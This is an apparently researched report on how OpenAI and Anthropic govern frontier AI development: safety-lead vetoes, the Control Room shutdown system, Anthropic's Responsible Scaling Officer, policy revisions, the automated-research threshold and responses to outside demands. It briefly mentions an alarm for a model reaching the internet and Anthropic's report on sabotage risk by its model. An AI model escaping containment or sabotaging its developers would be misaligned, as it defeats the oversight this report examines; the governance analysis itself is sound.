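This reverses the burden of proof that responsible AI staff complained about in the interview studies. An OpenAI engineer on call has to stop unless someone can prove it is safe to continue. A written rule also makes it easier for a junior employee to stop an expensive run, because nobody can fairly accuse her of overreacting when she follows it.

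The arrangement failed an early test in the September incident. The monitoring system raised an alarm within 15 minutes, and a person acknowledged it three minutes later, but the automatic shutdown didn't work and nobody stopped the run by hand until two and a half hours later. If the 30-minute rule applied to this alarm, staff missed the deadline by about two hours. They may have been working out what had happened, lacked a quick way to stop the run, or hesitated to interrupt it.

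OpenAI has since dealt with the technical part of the problem. In November it introduced Control Room, a system that can stop a research model's output within 35 seconds of an order. According to 日本時事新聞, it cuts off the model at the level of the computers that run it, so it works even if the researcher's own program has no stop function. If Control Room itself breaks down, the most advanced research models stop too. But the system can't help if the person on call is afraid to use it.

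### A veto for the safety lead

OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September, proposed a more formal check, in which staff would write a safety case before starting or continuing reinforcement learning on an advanced model. Google requires similar documents for its riskiest models. OpenAI called such documents an "aspirational north star", because it doubts that AI developers can yet make them as rigorous as those for aircraft or nuclear power stations.

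According to *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, 卜's article for a Chinese financial news site, a colleague from another team then writes a dissenting report on weaknesses in the argument, and the training team has to answer it. Senior leaders, including the head or a vice president of research, the safety lead and the chief scientist, then review the safety case, and each of them can veto the run. The SSC also gets access to the document.

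Any one of these three leaders can stop the run, so the safety lead has a veto even though the other two run research and have an interest in proceeding. This is much stronger than a vote, which the safety lead would lose two to one. It is the clearest formal veto that any safety executive at OpenAI has had.

It is unclear from the guidelines whether the chief executive could overrule a veto, as he can overrule the SAG on a release. If he could, the veto wouldn't count as strong. The head of preparedness isn't on the list either, unless OpenAI regards him as the safety lead. The veto also covers training, so a safety lead who let a run go ahead and later disliked the finished model could only give advice.

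The guidelines also make the leaders of a run responsible for its safety case and for handling any incident, and count this in their performance reviews. That could do as much good as the veto. The ethics staff whom Metcalf and colleagues studied had wanted something similar. IT之家's *OpenAI提出前沿AI训练安全指导原则* (2026), another Chinese report, notes that OpenAI worded the guidelines as recommendations and had begun to carry them out. The number of runs that have gone through the full procedure is not public.

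OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November, describes two later safety reviews that a model must pass, one before employees can use it in their ordinary work and another before outsiders can use it. The first matters because a model that employees use this way can reach the internet, the company's internal messages and its source code. If the evidence is insufficient, the company can stop training or hold back a release. The SAG may check decisions at each stage, and the SSC oversees them.

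| Decision | Who can stop it | Where the right comes from |
|---|---|---|
| Start or continue advanced reinforcement learning | Research head or vice president, safety lead, or chief scientist | Guidelines of September 2026, which OpenAI is still introducing |
| Let a run continue after a top-priority alarm | On-call safety, security and research teams | Practice announced in August 2026 |
| Let employees use a model in ordinary work | Safety review, which the SAG may check | Document of November 2026 |
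| Release a model | Chief executive or delegate; SSC | Preparedness Framework; commitments to two attorneys general |

### Whether staff feel free to object

These procedures depend on people being willing to write a critical report or stop a colleague's run. In October 2026, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. Wang had co-led the company's work on safety cases, the documents that the new vetoes rely on.

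OpenAI accused the researchers of a breach of trust, CBS News reported in *OpenAI defends firing AI safety researchers over alleged "breach of trust"*. The researchers deny leaking to the press and say they dealt with outside organisations as their jobs required. In *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, a letter to the SSC, the SAG and others, Korbak, Wang and Balesni argue that the rules were unclear and that the dismissals have made former colleagues afraid to speak. Outsiders can't tell who is right about the conduct. But even if OpenAI had good grounds, employees who don't know where the limits are will probably be more cautious, including the colleague who has to write the dissenting report.

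David Robinson, who led the safety reports for 12 launches, resigned at about the same time. According to The News International's *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits* (2026), he blamed OpenAI's culture rather than a missing rule, and argued that rushing from one launch to the next leaves too little room for care. He left before OpenAI introduced Control Room and its November reviews, but his complaint would apply to them too, since people in a hurry can also rush a review.

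Outside evaluators could check whether staff use the new rights. In September, Altman promised these evaluators access similar to employees'. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) found that the pilot programme appeared much more restrictive. Evaluators who can test a model but can't read the dissenting reports would learn little about who prevailed in an argument over it.

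### From executives to procedures

Some power at OpenAI has moved to procedures. Less of it came from a named executive than one might think, since the head of preparedness never had a published right to block a release. The bigger change is that work on advanced models now stops by default in situations where someone previously had to request a stop.

Procedures have advantages over a single executive. An alarm still works when a post is vacant or its holder has just changed jobs, and concern about promotion can't affect it. But people have to decide how sensitive the alarm should be and how much evidence a safety case needs. If those people work for the research department, the department will strongly influence the result without having to overrule anyone.

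The chief executive can also change the procedures. Under Appendix B, he decides on proposed changes to the framework after the SAG reviews them and makes a recommendation. In August OpenAI promised to "evolve" the framework, and eWeek described the planned change as a complete rewrite. No rewritten version seems to have appeared by early December. OpenAI's *Safety* page lists none among its posts from 7 October to 9 November, and the November document describes current practice without replacing the framework. In 2025 the company wrote that it expected to update the framework before it had a Critical model, but it has had such a model since at least 1 September.

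The published decision rules for releases are therefore still those of April 2025, which were written for less capable models, and the legal framework of May 2026 doesn't fill the gap. Under that framework, OpenAI applies its risk procedures to models it has released, but only in some cases to models it uses internally. Neither document includes the safety lead's veto over training. Adding the veto to the framework would make it harder to drop quietly, especially if the company also had to tell the SSC whenever the chief executive overruled it.

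The new procedures work best when the warning sign is clear, such as a model reaching the internet. A harder case would be a finished model that has triggered no clear warning but worries the SAG, when tests are inconclusive and a competitor is about to launch. The head of preparedness could ask for another month of testing, and the SAG could support him. The chief executive could still release the model the next day unless the SSC stopped him, and the directors would first have to learn of the disagreement.

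## How much power does Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer have?

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer (RSO) must approve the company's assessments of severe risk and the plans that follow from them. This gives the RSO more formal authority than OpenAI's head of preparedness, who can only advise. But the chief executive must also approve them, and Anthropic's policy has no rule for resolving a disagreement between the two. Since February 2026, the policy has also required the company to stop in only a few situations.

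### What the officer approves

Under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the officer approves "relevant" decisions to develop or release models, reviews major contracts, monitors whether the work has enough resources, and decides how to interpret the policy. The officer also receives reports of violations and proposes changes to the policy. This version, 3.4, took effect on 8 July 2026, and Anthropic (2026) still listed it as the newest on 2 December.

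Anthropic has publicly promised to obtain its Responsible Scaling Officer's approval for releases, so going ahead after the officer refused would break that promise. OpenAI's chief executive, by contrast, can reject his advisers' objections without breaking any rule.

The officer's approval matters most for the Risk Report, which Anthropic publishes every three to six months. The company's experts assess the dangers of its models and draft the report, and other employees look for weaknesses in it. The chief executive and the officer make the "ultimate determination" about whether the assessment is good enough and what the company may do next. They then send their decision, the report and the internal criticism to the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which elects most of the board.

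Suppose Dario Amodei, the chief executive, wants to release a model and the officer thinks its safeguards are too weak. If the policy requires both approvals, the officer can stop the release. If it only requires them to decide together, Amodei would probably get his way because he is more senior. The wording fits the first reading better, because the policy also lists approving such decisions as a separate duty of the officer. But it has no procedure for a deadlock, such as taking the decision to the board. It also doesn't specify who can appoint or dismiss the officer, so a determined chief executive might be able to replace him with someone who would approve the release.

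Risk Reports don't coincide with model releases, which further weakens the officer's position. Anthropic must publish a separate analysis when it releases a model significantly more capable than those it has already analysed publicly, but the two-signature procedure applies only to the Risk Report. For other decisions, the officer relies on his general duty to approve "relevant" ones. He probably decides which are relevant, since his job includes making judgement calls about the policy. The number of launches he has a say in could therefore depend heavily on how assertive he is.

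The officer must also rely on his own influence to carry out his duty to oversee resources, because the policy gives him no budget and doesn't let him move engineers or computing power between projects. He could perhaps withhold approval until a safety team had the staff it needed, which is more leverage than most CSOs have over a chief financial officer.

Contract reviews matter because a large customer may want a model with fewer restrictions. But the officer checks contracts only against the Responsible Scaling Policy, which covers only catastrophic risks. A contract that raised other ethical questions, as in Anthropic's dispute with the US military, would fall mainly under the company's usage policy.

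### The board, the Trust and the staff

*Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2023), written by the lawyers who drafted the Trust for Anthropic, explains that it gives experts in AI and ethics the power, over time, to elect a majority of the board. According to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), which the company filed before selling shares to the public, the trustees have no financial interest in the company and can generally remove the directors they elect. The seven co-founders jointly hold 50.1 per cent of the votes on most other matters, including the election of the remaining directors.

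The Trust's independence has limits. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, a close reading of the filing, the blogger Mowshowitz (2026) concludes that the founders and employees together can overrule the Trust, and calls it a good governance body but "not an AI safety body". Before the company listed its shares, Fortune (2026) also described a "kill switch" that a supermajority of investors could use. The Trust is therefore better able to restrain a chief executive who has lost his co-founders' support than one who still has it.

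The chief executive and the officer propose changes to the safety policy, and the board approves them in consultation with the Trust. Being consulted doesn't let the trustees block a change, though they could later replace the directors who voted for it. Since April 2026 the trustees have also been able to demand an outside review of a Risk Report, and Anthropic needs their approval for the reviewers it chooses. The reviewing organisation can't have a financial interest in Anthropic, and the people doing the review can't have close personal relationships with anyone there.

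The Trust has a veto in one situation: if a comparison with the danger of competitors' models plays a major role in Anthropic's decision to go ahead with a launch, both the board and the Trust must explicitly approve the Risk Report. Google's governance function can decide by itself how much weight to give that danger. Because the trustees would gain nothing from the launch, their approval power is closer to a strong veto than anything the officer has.

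It also gives the officer a way around the chief executive. If Amodei rejected an objection because a rival was about to launch something similar, the officer could use his right to interpret the policy and rule that the decision now depended on the comparison with rivals. The decision would then need the trustees' agreement. Amodei might dispute that ruling, and again the policy doesn't settle whose view would prevail.

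Employees can report a breach of the policy anonymously to at least one executive who doesn't answer to the officer. If the complaint is about the officer, at least one recipient must be a board member. The board learns of all such reports every quarter. Anthropic says it "may" give public notice of serious ones but doesn't promise to. At least 200 employees receive each Risk Report without redactions. Until July, all staff with regular clearance did, but Anthropic narrowed the group because the company was growing and some information had become too sensitive to share that widely.

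About once a year, an outside firm checks whether Anthropic followed the policy's main procedures. The firm doesn't judge the results, so Anthropic would pass if the officer approved every report on time, even if all those approvals were mistaken.

### Two co-founders in the post

Two of Anthropic's co-founders have held the job. Sam McCandlish held it until the company revised the policy in October 2024. Jared Kaplan then took over, and McCandlish stayed on as chief technology officer, according to AI Productivity, a technology website. Kaplan (2023) had already given his title as chief science officer in *Written Statement for AI Insight Forum*, his evidence for the US Senate. Version 3.4 of the policy doesn't name the officer, so it doesn't confirm whether Kaplan still holds the post in December 2026.

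As a co-founder, Kaplan understands training experiments well enough to question the people who run them, and he belongs to the small group that controls half the votes. Amodei could hardly dismiss him over a delayed launch without starting a quarrel among the founders, whereas a safety executive hired from outside might lose the job within a week.

The main disadvantage is that Kaplan has an interest in approving models. As chief science officer, he would be holding up research he helps to lead if he refused, and as a co-founder he presumably owns enough of the company to care about its share price. For researchers who want to report a breach, the usual person to tell may also be their most senior colleague. European law would not let a data protection officer review his own decisions like this. Kaplan also has two demanding jobs, and an officer short of time is more likely to approve what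 his staff submit.

Whether expertise or independence matters more depends on the danger. A senior scientist is more likely to notice that a test has missed something. But when everyone already understands the problem and only has to decide whether to wait, it helps to have someone who loses nothing by waiting. Anthropic could keep Kaplan's expertise and also require a signature from someone the trustees appoint.

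### Lapses and added safeguards

The process has caught some of the company's own mistakes. Anthropic (2026) lists four that it found in October 2024, when it reviewed the policy's first year:

- Staff completed one round of tests three days after the three-month deadline.
- They replaced some placeholder tests of how well models work by themselves, without updating the policy, although one could read its wording as requiring that.
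- Some tests left out basic techniques for getting the best performance from a model.
- In one area, staff had not designed the tests to show that a model was a safe distance below the danger level.

Anthropic judged that these lapses posed minimal risk, which is easy to accept for the three-day delay. The missing techniques are more worrying because a test that doesn't bring out a model's full abilities may make a dangerous model look safe, although Anthropic thought a serious underestimate was unlikely. The company then extended the interval between tests from three months to six, arguing that the shorter deadline had led to rushed work. It also dropped the fixed safety margin because nobody could yet measure it reliably. Both reasons are plausible, but the changes show that a company can end a breach of its own rules by changing them.

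The policy has also led to stronger safeguards. For models that could significantly help people with basic technical training make chemical or biological weapons, Anthropic uses filters to block dangerous requests and pays outsiders to find ways past them. But in May 2025 it narrowed the security standard for these models so that it no longer covered theft by sophisticated insiders. Anthropic reasoned that few employees could steal a model and that they didn't significantly affect the risk.

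In February 2026 Anthropic decided that Claude Opus 4.6 had not reached a threshold for automating AI research, but admitted that it was becoming harder to be sure. Because of this doubt, it published a report on the risk of sabotage by the model, as it had promised to do for any model clearly more capable than the one before. It did not describe any delay. The company has since paid more attention to what happens before a release. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, has a section on a review that takes place before employees can use a new model.

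### What version 3.0 took away

*Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research organisation GovAI, reports that in the first version of the policy, from September 2023, Anthropic promised to pause development and deployment if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of danger. The company also made procedural promises, such as appointing a Responsible Scaling Officer. Both kinds of promise lasted until version 2.2. A version from this period, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, required the company to promptly reduce the risk to an acceptable level if a model needed safeguards that weren't ready.

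Version 3.0 of the policy, which took effect on 24 February 2026, kept the officer but dropped the unconditional promise. It separates the measures Anthropic plans to take regardless of what its competitors do from more demanding recommendations for the whole industry, which Anthropic says it "cannot commit to following" alone.

Anthropic's main reason for the change is that the danger from AI depends on several developers. It argues that if a careful developer stopped while others continued, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the careful one would lose its ability to do safety research. It concedes that this hasn't happened yet. It also found fixed lists of safeguards for future models too rigid, because nobody can yet say in detail which tests and protections those models will need. It replaced the old promise with public safety goals, regular Risk Reports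 and outside reviews. Kaplan defended the change publicly.

Critics think Anthropic gave up the one part of the policy that could have hurt it. *The Trillion-Dollar Pause*, an essay on who could still delay the company's next training run, compares the old policy to a mast that Anthropic tied itself to and then untied itself from. The essay considers five possible restraints and finds that four, including the policy, have failed or never worked. The fifth is a board that answers to something other than the share price. Mowshowitz (2026) is less harsh in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, crediting the company with a relatively strong safety culture but considering it still inadequate.

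Anthropic's argument is convincing for a long pause. If the company stopped for two years and nobody else did, its safeguards would protect very few people. The argument is much weaker for a delay of a month or two to repair a known fault, which would cost Anthropic some revenue but leave it able to do research. Anthropic could have retained the promise to stop and let the board and the Trust grant exceptions, so that someone had to justify each one.

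What remains is a set of conditional promises. They mainly concern "highly capable" models, meaning those that cross a threshold for automating AI research.

| Situation | What Anthropic promises |
|---|---|
| It has or will soon have such a model, and clear evidence shows that no competitor is close | To delay until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it loses its lead |
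| All competitors with such models can make that argument | To delay until its own safeguards are as good as theirs |
| A competitor adopts a clearly better safeguard that Anthropic could copy at similar cost | To try hard to match it, but not necessarily to delay |
| A competitor with weaker safeguards is close behind | No promise to delay |

The last situation is probably the normal one. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), an essay published on 30 November, argues for slowing AI down but describes stopping it as "both infeasible and undesirable". Amodei also wrote in the essay that leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart, according to *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026). If so, Anthropic will seldom have clear evidence that nobody is close.

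As a result, the officer's approval is a weaker check. Under the old policy, an officer who found that a required safeguard was missing could cite the rule and refuse to sign. The chief executive would then have had to break a public promise or ask the board to change it. Under version 3.4, the main question is whether a model's benefits justify its risks, and the officer's opinion on that counts no more than the chief executive's. An officer who objects has to persuade the chief executive, much like the responsible AI staff who had to persuade product managers.

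The change helps the officer in one way, by letting them refuse to approve a model because its overall risk is too high, even if it has every safeguard on the list. Under the old rules, it would have been hard to object to such a model. This is useful if the chief executive already trusts the officer, but much less so if they are in conflict.

The problem is worse because the officer, whose approval the policy requires, also joins the chief executive in proposing changes to the policy. Someone who applies the rules every day is well placed to see which ones don't work, but it is risky to rely on the officer to defend a rule that hinders his own research.

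### A threshold that depends on interpretation

In November 2026 Anthropic announced that it had met its threshold for automating AI research, which made the officer's power to interpret the policy unusually important. One way to meet the threshold is for AI capabilities to improve as much in one year as they otherwise would in two, plausibly because AI is doing much of the research. If effective computing power, which combines more hardware with better algorithms, normally grows ninefold in a year, two years' progress in one would be an 81-fold gain (nine times nine).

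The August Risk Report put the acceleration at less than a factor of two. METR reviewed the relevant section with access to the private version. According to Zinner's *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (2026), METR calculated that the report's figures implied a factor of 1.97. In the example above, that factor would give a gain of about 76-fold instead of 81-fold. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models in use on 15 July was low, but found it plausible that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold by then. Zinner adds that most of the researchers involved at METR and Anthropic leaned towards thinking Anthropic had not crossed it.

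The figures are so close that the result depends on the definition, which Anthropic had changed in April and again in July. Under the July wording, the company doesn't cross the threshold if progress is steady or slowing, even if progress would have been dramatically slower without AI. Anthropic said it wants to detect the start of runaway self-improvement and has found this difficult to define, which is a fair reason. But the officer helps propose the definition, interprets it and approves the report that applies it, so an outside reviewer like METR is a valuable check.

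On 10 November, in an amended share prospectus, Anthropic said that it had met the threshold, based on its expectations for future models and its overall rate of progress. In an earlier amendment, it had admitted that it noticed a significant acceleration in the past only after it had happened. Such delays limit any officer's power, because nobody can object to a change that the company's measurements haven't yet detected.

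Meeting the threshold doesn't oblige Anthropic to stop. It plans to keep logs of all critical AI development and have AI search them for threats, carry out ambitious security research, and test its models' values more systematically. Zinner reports that the company was still "evaluating the implications" of its decision.

### The delay in November

Less than three weeks later, Anthropic announced its most expensive known delay. It had postponed the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, to improve security and alignment. *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (The Straits Times, 2026) reports that the company had also delayed the full internal use of a frontier model. *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026) reports that it had paused the general release of new advanced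 models.

The delay seems to have produced real work. Anthropic moved staff to security and monitoring, and they found and fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems. Some were probably trivial, but finding so many suggests that the company's security was weaker than people may have realised when they signed its earlier approvals.

Amodei said that no incident had prompted the delay, and the conditional promises probably didn't require it. The delay therefore supports the company's claim that it will slow down without a binding rule, and counts against Mowshowitz's prediction in October that Anthropic wouldn't slow development on its own. The company had just listed its shares, so waiting was more awkward than a year earlier.

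The decision to delay is much weaker evidence of the officer's power. Amodei announced it and explained it as Anthropic's choice, and neither The Straits Times nor Lotz mentions the officer. Kaplan or a successor may have asked for the delay, or Amodei may have wanted it from the start, in which case the officer's approval made no difference.

Anthropic also introduced a 14-day wait between training a model that advances the frontier and using it in research meant to make later models more capable. Amodei had recommended 60 to 90 days for the industry, and The Straits Times links the difference to commercial pressure. Two weeks is short, but it gives the officer time to examine a finished model before Anthropic uses it to help build the next one.

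The next Risk Report is due by February 2027. The policy requires an outside review if the report covers a model that has crossed the threshold and the public version leaves out information that readers need to judge the risk. The chief executive, the board, the Trust or the officer can each decide alone that too much is missing, so this is the clearest power in the policy that the officer can use against the chief executive's wishes.

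## Have responsible AI executives led AI companies to grant outside demands?

There is no well-documented case of a responsible AI executive at Microsoft, Google, OpenAI or Anthropic persuading the company to grant an outside demand. In the best-known disputes, chief executives and other top managers announced the decisions, usually under pressure from the press, staff, customers or the law. Responsible AI executives may still have had some undocumented influence, because they would mostly use it in private.

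Nobody seems to have tested this question statistically for AI companies. The 2015 study that linked board committees and reports to more settlements with activists used data that end in 2009, before responsible AI executives existed. The closest thing to a dataset comes from Pi, Lichner and colleagues (2026), who collected 43 disputes in *Push and Pushback in Contesting AI*. In each, people made specific demands of an organisation that built, used or regulated AI. They stopped adding cases when new ones no longer revealed new tactics or outcomes, so the collection is good for learning how organisations respond but can't show how often they grant demands. Its categories also don't include whether the organisation had a responsible AI executive.

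The study suggests that demands succeed when the harm is immediate, people can easily see who caused it, and a cheap alternative exists. Organisations gave way to such demands within a year. In 2020, for example, the British government withdrew an algorithm for grading school exams and used teachers' assessments instead. Organisations resisted when the harm lay in the future and the demand threatened something central to them. Many demands about AI safety fit this description.

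That leaves individual cases as the only evidence on executives.

### Google's military work

In 2018 Google was working on Project Maven, in which the Pentagon used AI to analyse video from drones. Staff leaked details to the press and then signed an open letter against the project, according to the *State of AI Ethics Report (Volume 6, February 2022)*. The Next Web reports that about 4,000 employees signed and that Google let the contract lapse. Diane Greene, who ran Google's cloud business, told staff that the company would not renew it. Sundar Pichai, the chief executive, then published AI principles that included a pledge not to build weapons.

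A responsible AI executive is very unlikely to have caused Google's concession to the protest, because Google set up its formal ethics reviews afterwards, to apply its new principles. The protest led to the reviews, much as boycotts and shareholder proposals led older companies to set up board committees.

Google gave up one contract and, for a time, the chance of similar ones. It dropped the pledge in February 2025. Demis Hassabis, who heads Google DeepMind, and James Manyika, a senior vice president whose responsibilities include technology's effects on society, defended the decision in a blog post, arguing that democracies should lead in AI. Manyika's job is close to that of a responsible AI executive, so executives in such roles can also help justify withdrawing a concession.

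Employees had less success against Project Nimbus, a contract with the Israeli government that they began protesting in 2021. Pi and colleagues report that the contract prevents Google from withdrawing its services. An executive who wanted to stop such a project would have to object before the company signed the contract, but protesters usually learn of a contract only after it is signed.

In April 2026 Google again went ahead with military work despite objections that employees had sent to Pichai. It agreed to let the Pentagon use Gemini on classified networks for "any lawful government purpose", according to Tom's Hardware's *Google signs classified Pentagon AI deal*.

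Two months earlier, Google had quietly left a $100 million Pentagon contest to build voice controls for drone swarms, although its proposal had been among the successful ones. Bloomberg's *Google Drops Out of Pentagon Drone Swarm Contest After Advancing* (2026) reports that the decision followed an internal ethics review, though Google's official reason was "resourcing". This is the best evidence in these disputes that a review can stop a project. But it wasn't a concession, since nobody outside the company is known to have asked Google to withdraw. Leaving one contest was also a much smaller loss for Google than refusing all classified work would have been. The two decisions fit the prediction that top executives accept a reviewer's refusal when it does little damage to the business.

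### Microsoft and the Israeli military

On 6 August 2025 the Guardian reported that an Israeli military unit was using Azure, Microsoft's cloud service, to store recordings of phone calls made by Palestinians. CTech reports that there were millions of calls and that Microsoft employees had been protesting for months. Nine days after the Guardian article, Microsoft (2025) announced a formal review by the law firm Covington & Burling. On 25 September, Brad Smith told staff that the company had cut off some of the unit's storage and AI services.

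Smith (2025), in *Update on ongoing Microsoft review*, based the decision on Microsoft's standard terms of service, which ban the use of its technology for mass surveillance of civilians. He didn't mention Natasha Crampton or the Office of Responsible AI. Smith co-leads the Responsible AI Council, so somebody with responsible AI duties announced this concession. But he is also Microsoft's president and oversees its legal affairs, and a law firm's review of a customer's compliance looks more like part of that job. Crampton's reviews cover AI products, and much of this dispute was about ordinary data storage.

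The case also shows how little an internal reviewer may be able to find out. Microsoft promises not to look at its customers' content, so the review had to rely on the company's own accounts, documents and messages. Smith thanked the Guardian, whose sources had information that Microsoft could not access. Even an executive with a strong veto might have had no grounds to use it until the newspaper published its report.

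The concession covered only certain subscriptions, and Microsoft kept its cybersecurity work for Israel. The concession may also have achieved little. Sources told the Guardian that the unit had moved the data within days of the article and planned to transfer it to Amazon's cloud, according to an extract published by the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre. Lawfare reports that Israeli military officials told local media they had backed up the data and that their operations were unharmed. The officials had a reason to play down the damage, but if they were right, Microsoft enforced its rule and the surveillance continued elsewhere, which is a clear case of means–ends decoupling.

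### Google's missing safety report

Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025 without a model card, the document that explains how a company built and tested a model. At an international summit in 2024, Google had promised to report publicly on its models' abilities and risks. *Google's latest AI model is missing a key safety report* (Nolan and Kahn, 2025) drew attention to the missing card in April. Google published a six-page card three weeks after the release, and later in April added that unnamed outsiders had tested the model. It published a longer report in June.

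In August, 60 British lawmakers signed a letter to Hassabis that the campaign group PauseAI had organised. *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of 'breach of trust'* (Nolan, 2025) reports that the lawmakers wanted Google to publish safety results on a fixed timetable, name the outside testers, and count a model as deployed as soon as the public could use it, so that the rules would also cover a "preview". A spokesperson replied that Google was keeping its commitments and named the UK AI Security Institute as one of the testers, but made none of the promises the lawmakers had asked for.

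The lawmakers got much of what they wanted, but it's unclear how much they contributed to it. Google had published most of the missing information before they wrote, so the press coverage in the spring is more likely to have been the cause than their letter. Google may also have already planned the longer report, since it said in May that one would accompany the final version. The company now publishes much more, including over 90 pages on Gemini 4 Argon. But California's SB 53 has since required large developers to publish summaries of their risk assessments when they release a model, and to disclose how much outside evaluators were involved.

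No responsible AI executive visibly took part in the dispute. Someone on Google DeepMind's responsibility team presumably worked on the reports and may have argued for publishing them sooner.

### Two concessions at OpenAI

In May 2024 the news site Vox reported that OpenAI had made departing employees promise not to criticise it, and that those who refused could lose shares they had already earned. Daniel Kokotajlo, who later revealed the Bing test in India, had refused to sign the agreement. Altman said he was embarrassed and had not known about the threat to people's shares. Within about a week, OpenAI told former employees it would not hold them to the promise.

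OpenAI's head of preparedness had no visible role in this concession. Jan Leike, who co-led the company's research on controlling AI smarter than people, added to the pressure by resigning that week and saying publicly that safety had taken second place to products. OpenAI said it had never taken back anyone's shares, so the concession cost it almost no cash, but it lost a way of keeping critics quiet.

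OpenAI made a larger concession in 2025, when it dropped a plan to free its business from the control of the nonprofit that founded it. Former employees and others had objected to the plan, and the attorneys general of Delaware and California could have challenged it in court. In May, OpenAI announced that the nonprofit would keep control, and credited its talks with civic leaders and both attorneys general. The board's Safety and Security Committee had been able to delay releases since September 2024, and the agreement that followed in October 2025 gave that power a legal basis.

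Outside pressure led Google to set up ethics reviews after Project Maven, and at OpenAI it strengthened an existing safety body. But OpenAI would have to answer to two state governments if it broke its commitments, whereas Google could drop its weapons pledge at any time.

### Anthropic and the Pentagon

In early 2026 the US Department of War (the administration's name for the Pentagon) demanded that Anthropic loosen its rules to allow any lawful use of Claude. Anthropic's *Complaint for Declaratory and Injunctive Relief* (2026) says that the company agreed to most of this, but kept its bans on mass surveillance of Americans and on lethal autonomous warfare. The Pentagon set a deadline of 27 February and threatened to drop Claude, declare Anthropic a "supply chain risk", and use the Defense Production Act to force the company to comply.

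Anthropic refused the day before the deadline. In *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War*, Amodei (2026) wrote that today's AI is too unreliable for fully autonomous weapons, and that the law has not caught up with the surveillance AI makes possible. President Trump then ordered federal agencies to stop using Claude, and the Pentagon labeled the company a risk, as it had threatened to do.

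Amodei, the chief executive, spoke for the company throughout. Neither that statement nor *Where things stand with the Department of War* (Amodei, 2026) mentions the Responsible Scaling Officer. The two limits come from Anthropic's usage policy, and the Responsible Scaling Policy doesn't make the officer responsible for administering it. The officer could still well have advised Amodei as a co-founder.

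No other decision in these disputes put as much money at risk. Anthropic's finance chief told a court that the government's actions could cut the company's 2026 revenue by "multiple billions of dollars", according to The Standard's *Anthropic executives say Pentagon blacklisting could hit billions in sales harm reputation*. More than 100 business customers had asked what the dispute meant for them. Anthropic made these claims while seeking a court's protection, and only days earlier Amodei had written that the designation did not affect the vast majority of customers. Both could be true, because a nervous customer may leave even if the designation doesn't apply to it.

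The courts have since split. In August a California judge found that the Pentagon's designation of Anthropic as a supply chain risk was "unlawful retaliation" (Kelley (2026), in *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’*). In September an appeals court in Washington voted two to one to uphold a parallel designation under a different rule, so the Pentagon can keep Claude out of its work (Huamani (2026), in *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*). The majority thought the Pentagon could reasonably fear that Anthropic would alter Claude to block military uses. On that reasoning, a supplier's readiness to enforce its own limits can count against it with a customer.

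Anthropic's limits are also narrower than they may sound. During the dispute, it entered the drone contest that Google left, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic Made Pitch in Drone Swarm Contest During Pentagon Feud* (2026). A swarm that follows a person's spoken orders may be compatible with a ban on weapons that choose their own targets, but many campaigners would object to both the swarm and such weapons.

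### A letter to the government instead

The main new demand from staff in the second half of 2026 went to the US government rather than the companies. In July, 1,134 employees of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta asked the government for ways to slow AI development if necessary, according to *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI* (Stan, 2026). ABC7 Los Angeles' *Employees at the world’s biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown* (2026) describes the aim as giving safety and security measures time to catch up.

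The signatories may have believed that their own safety executives couldn't deliver this. An explanation more charitable to those executives is that no single company could. That was also Anthropic's reason for dropping its unconditional promise to pause.

OpenAI's later pauses were responses to its own security incidents, and Amodei presented Anthropic's delay in November as the company's choice, so these should not be counted as concessions to the letter.

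### Who decided, and whose rule they used

The table includes one more case from Pi and colleagues' collection, in which authors sued Anthropic for using pirated copies of their books.

| Demand | Main pressure | Who announced the response | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google: leave Project Maven (2018) | Staff and press | Head of cloud business; chief executive | Granted; weapons pledge removed in 2025 |
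| OpenAI: let former staff criticise it (2024) | Press and resignations | Chief executive | Granted |
| OpenAI: keep nonprofit control (2025) | Two attorneys general | Chief executive and board | Granted, with legal commitments |
| Google: report fully on Gemini 2.5 Pro (2025) | Press and lawmakers | A spokesperson | Partly granted |
| Microsoft: stop aiding surveillance in Gaza and the West Bank (2025) | Press and staff | President | Granted for one military unit |
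| Anthropic: compensate authors (2025) | Lawsuit | Settlement in court | $1.5 billion, and destruction of pirated files |
| Anthropic: lift two limits on military use (2026) | Its customer, the Pentagon | Chief executive | Refused |
| Google: stay out of classified military work (2026) | Staff | Not public | Refused |

The announcements came from the people one would expect to decide matters worth this much, though the person who announces a decision may not be the one who made it. Smith is the only one of these people with a formal role in overseeing responsible AI.

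The executives' offices might have contributed less visibly, by supplying the rule that the company applied. Written rules mattered in two of the disputes, in which Microsoft enforced its terms of service and Anthropic defended its usage policy. Such a rule makes it easier to act, because a company can say it is applying its existing policy rather than giving in to protesters. But Microsoft's rule was part of its standard contract, and Smith traced its principle back more than two decades, long before the company had a responsible AI office. It isn't publicly known who first proposed Anthropic's two limits.

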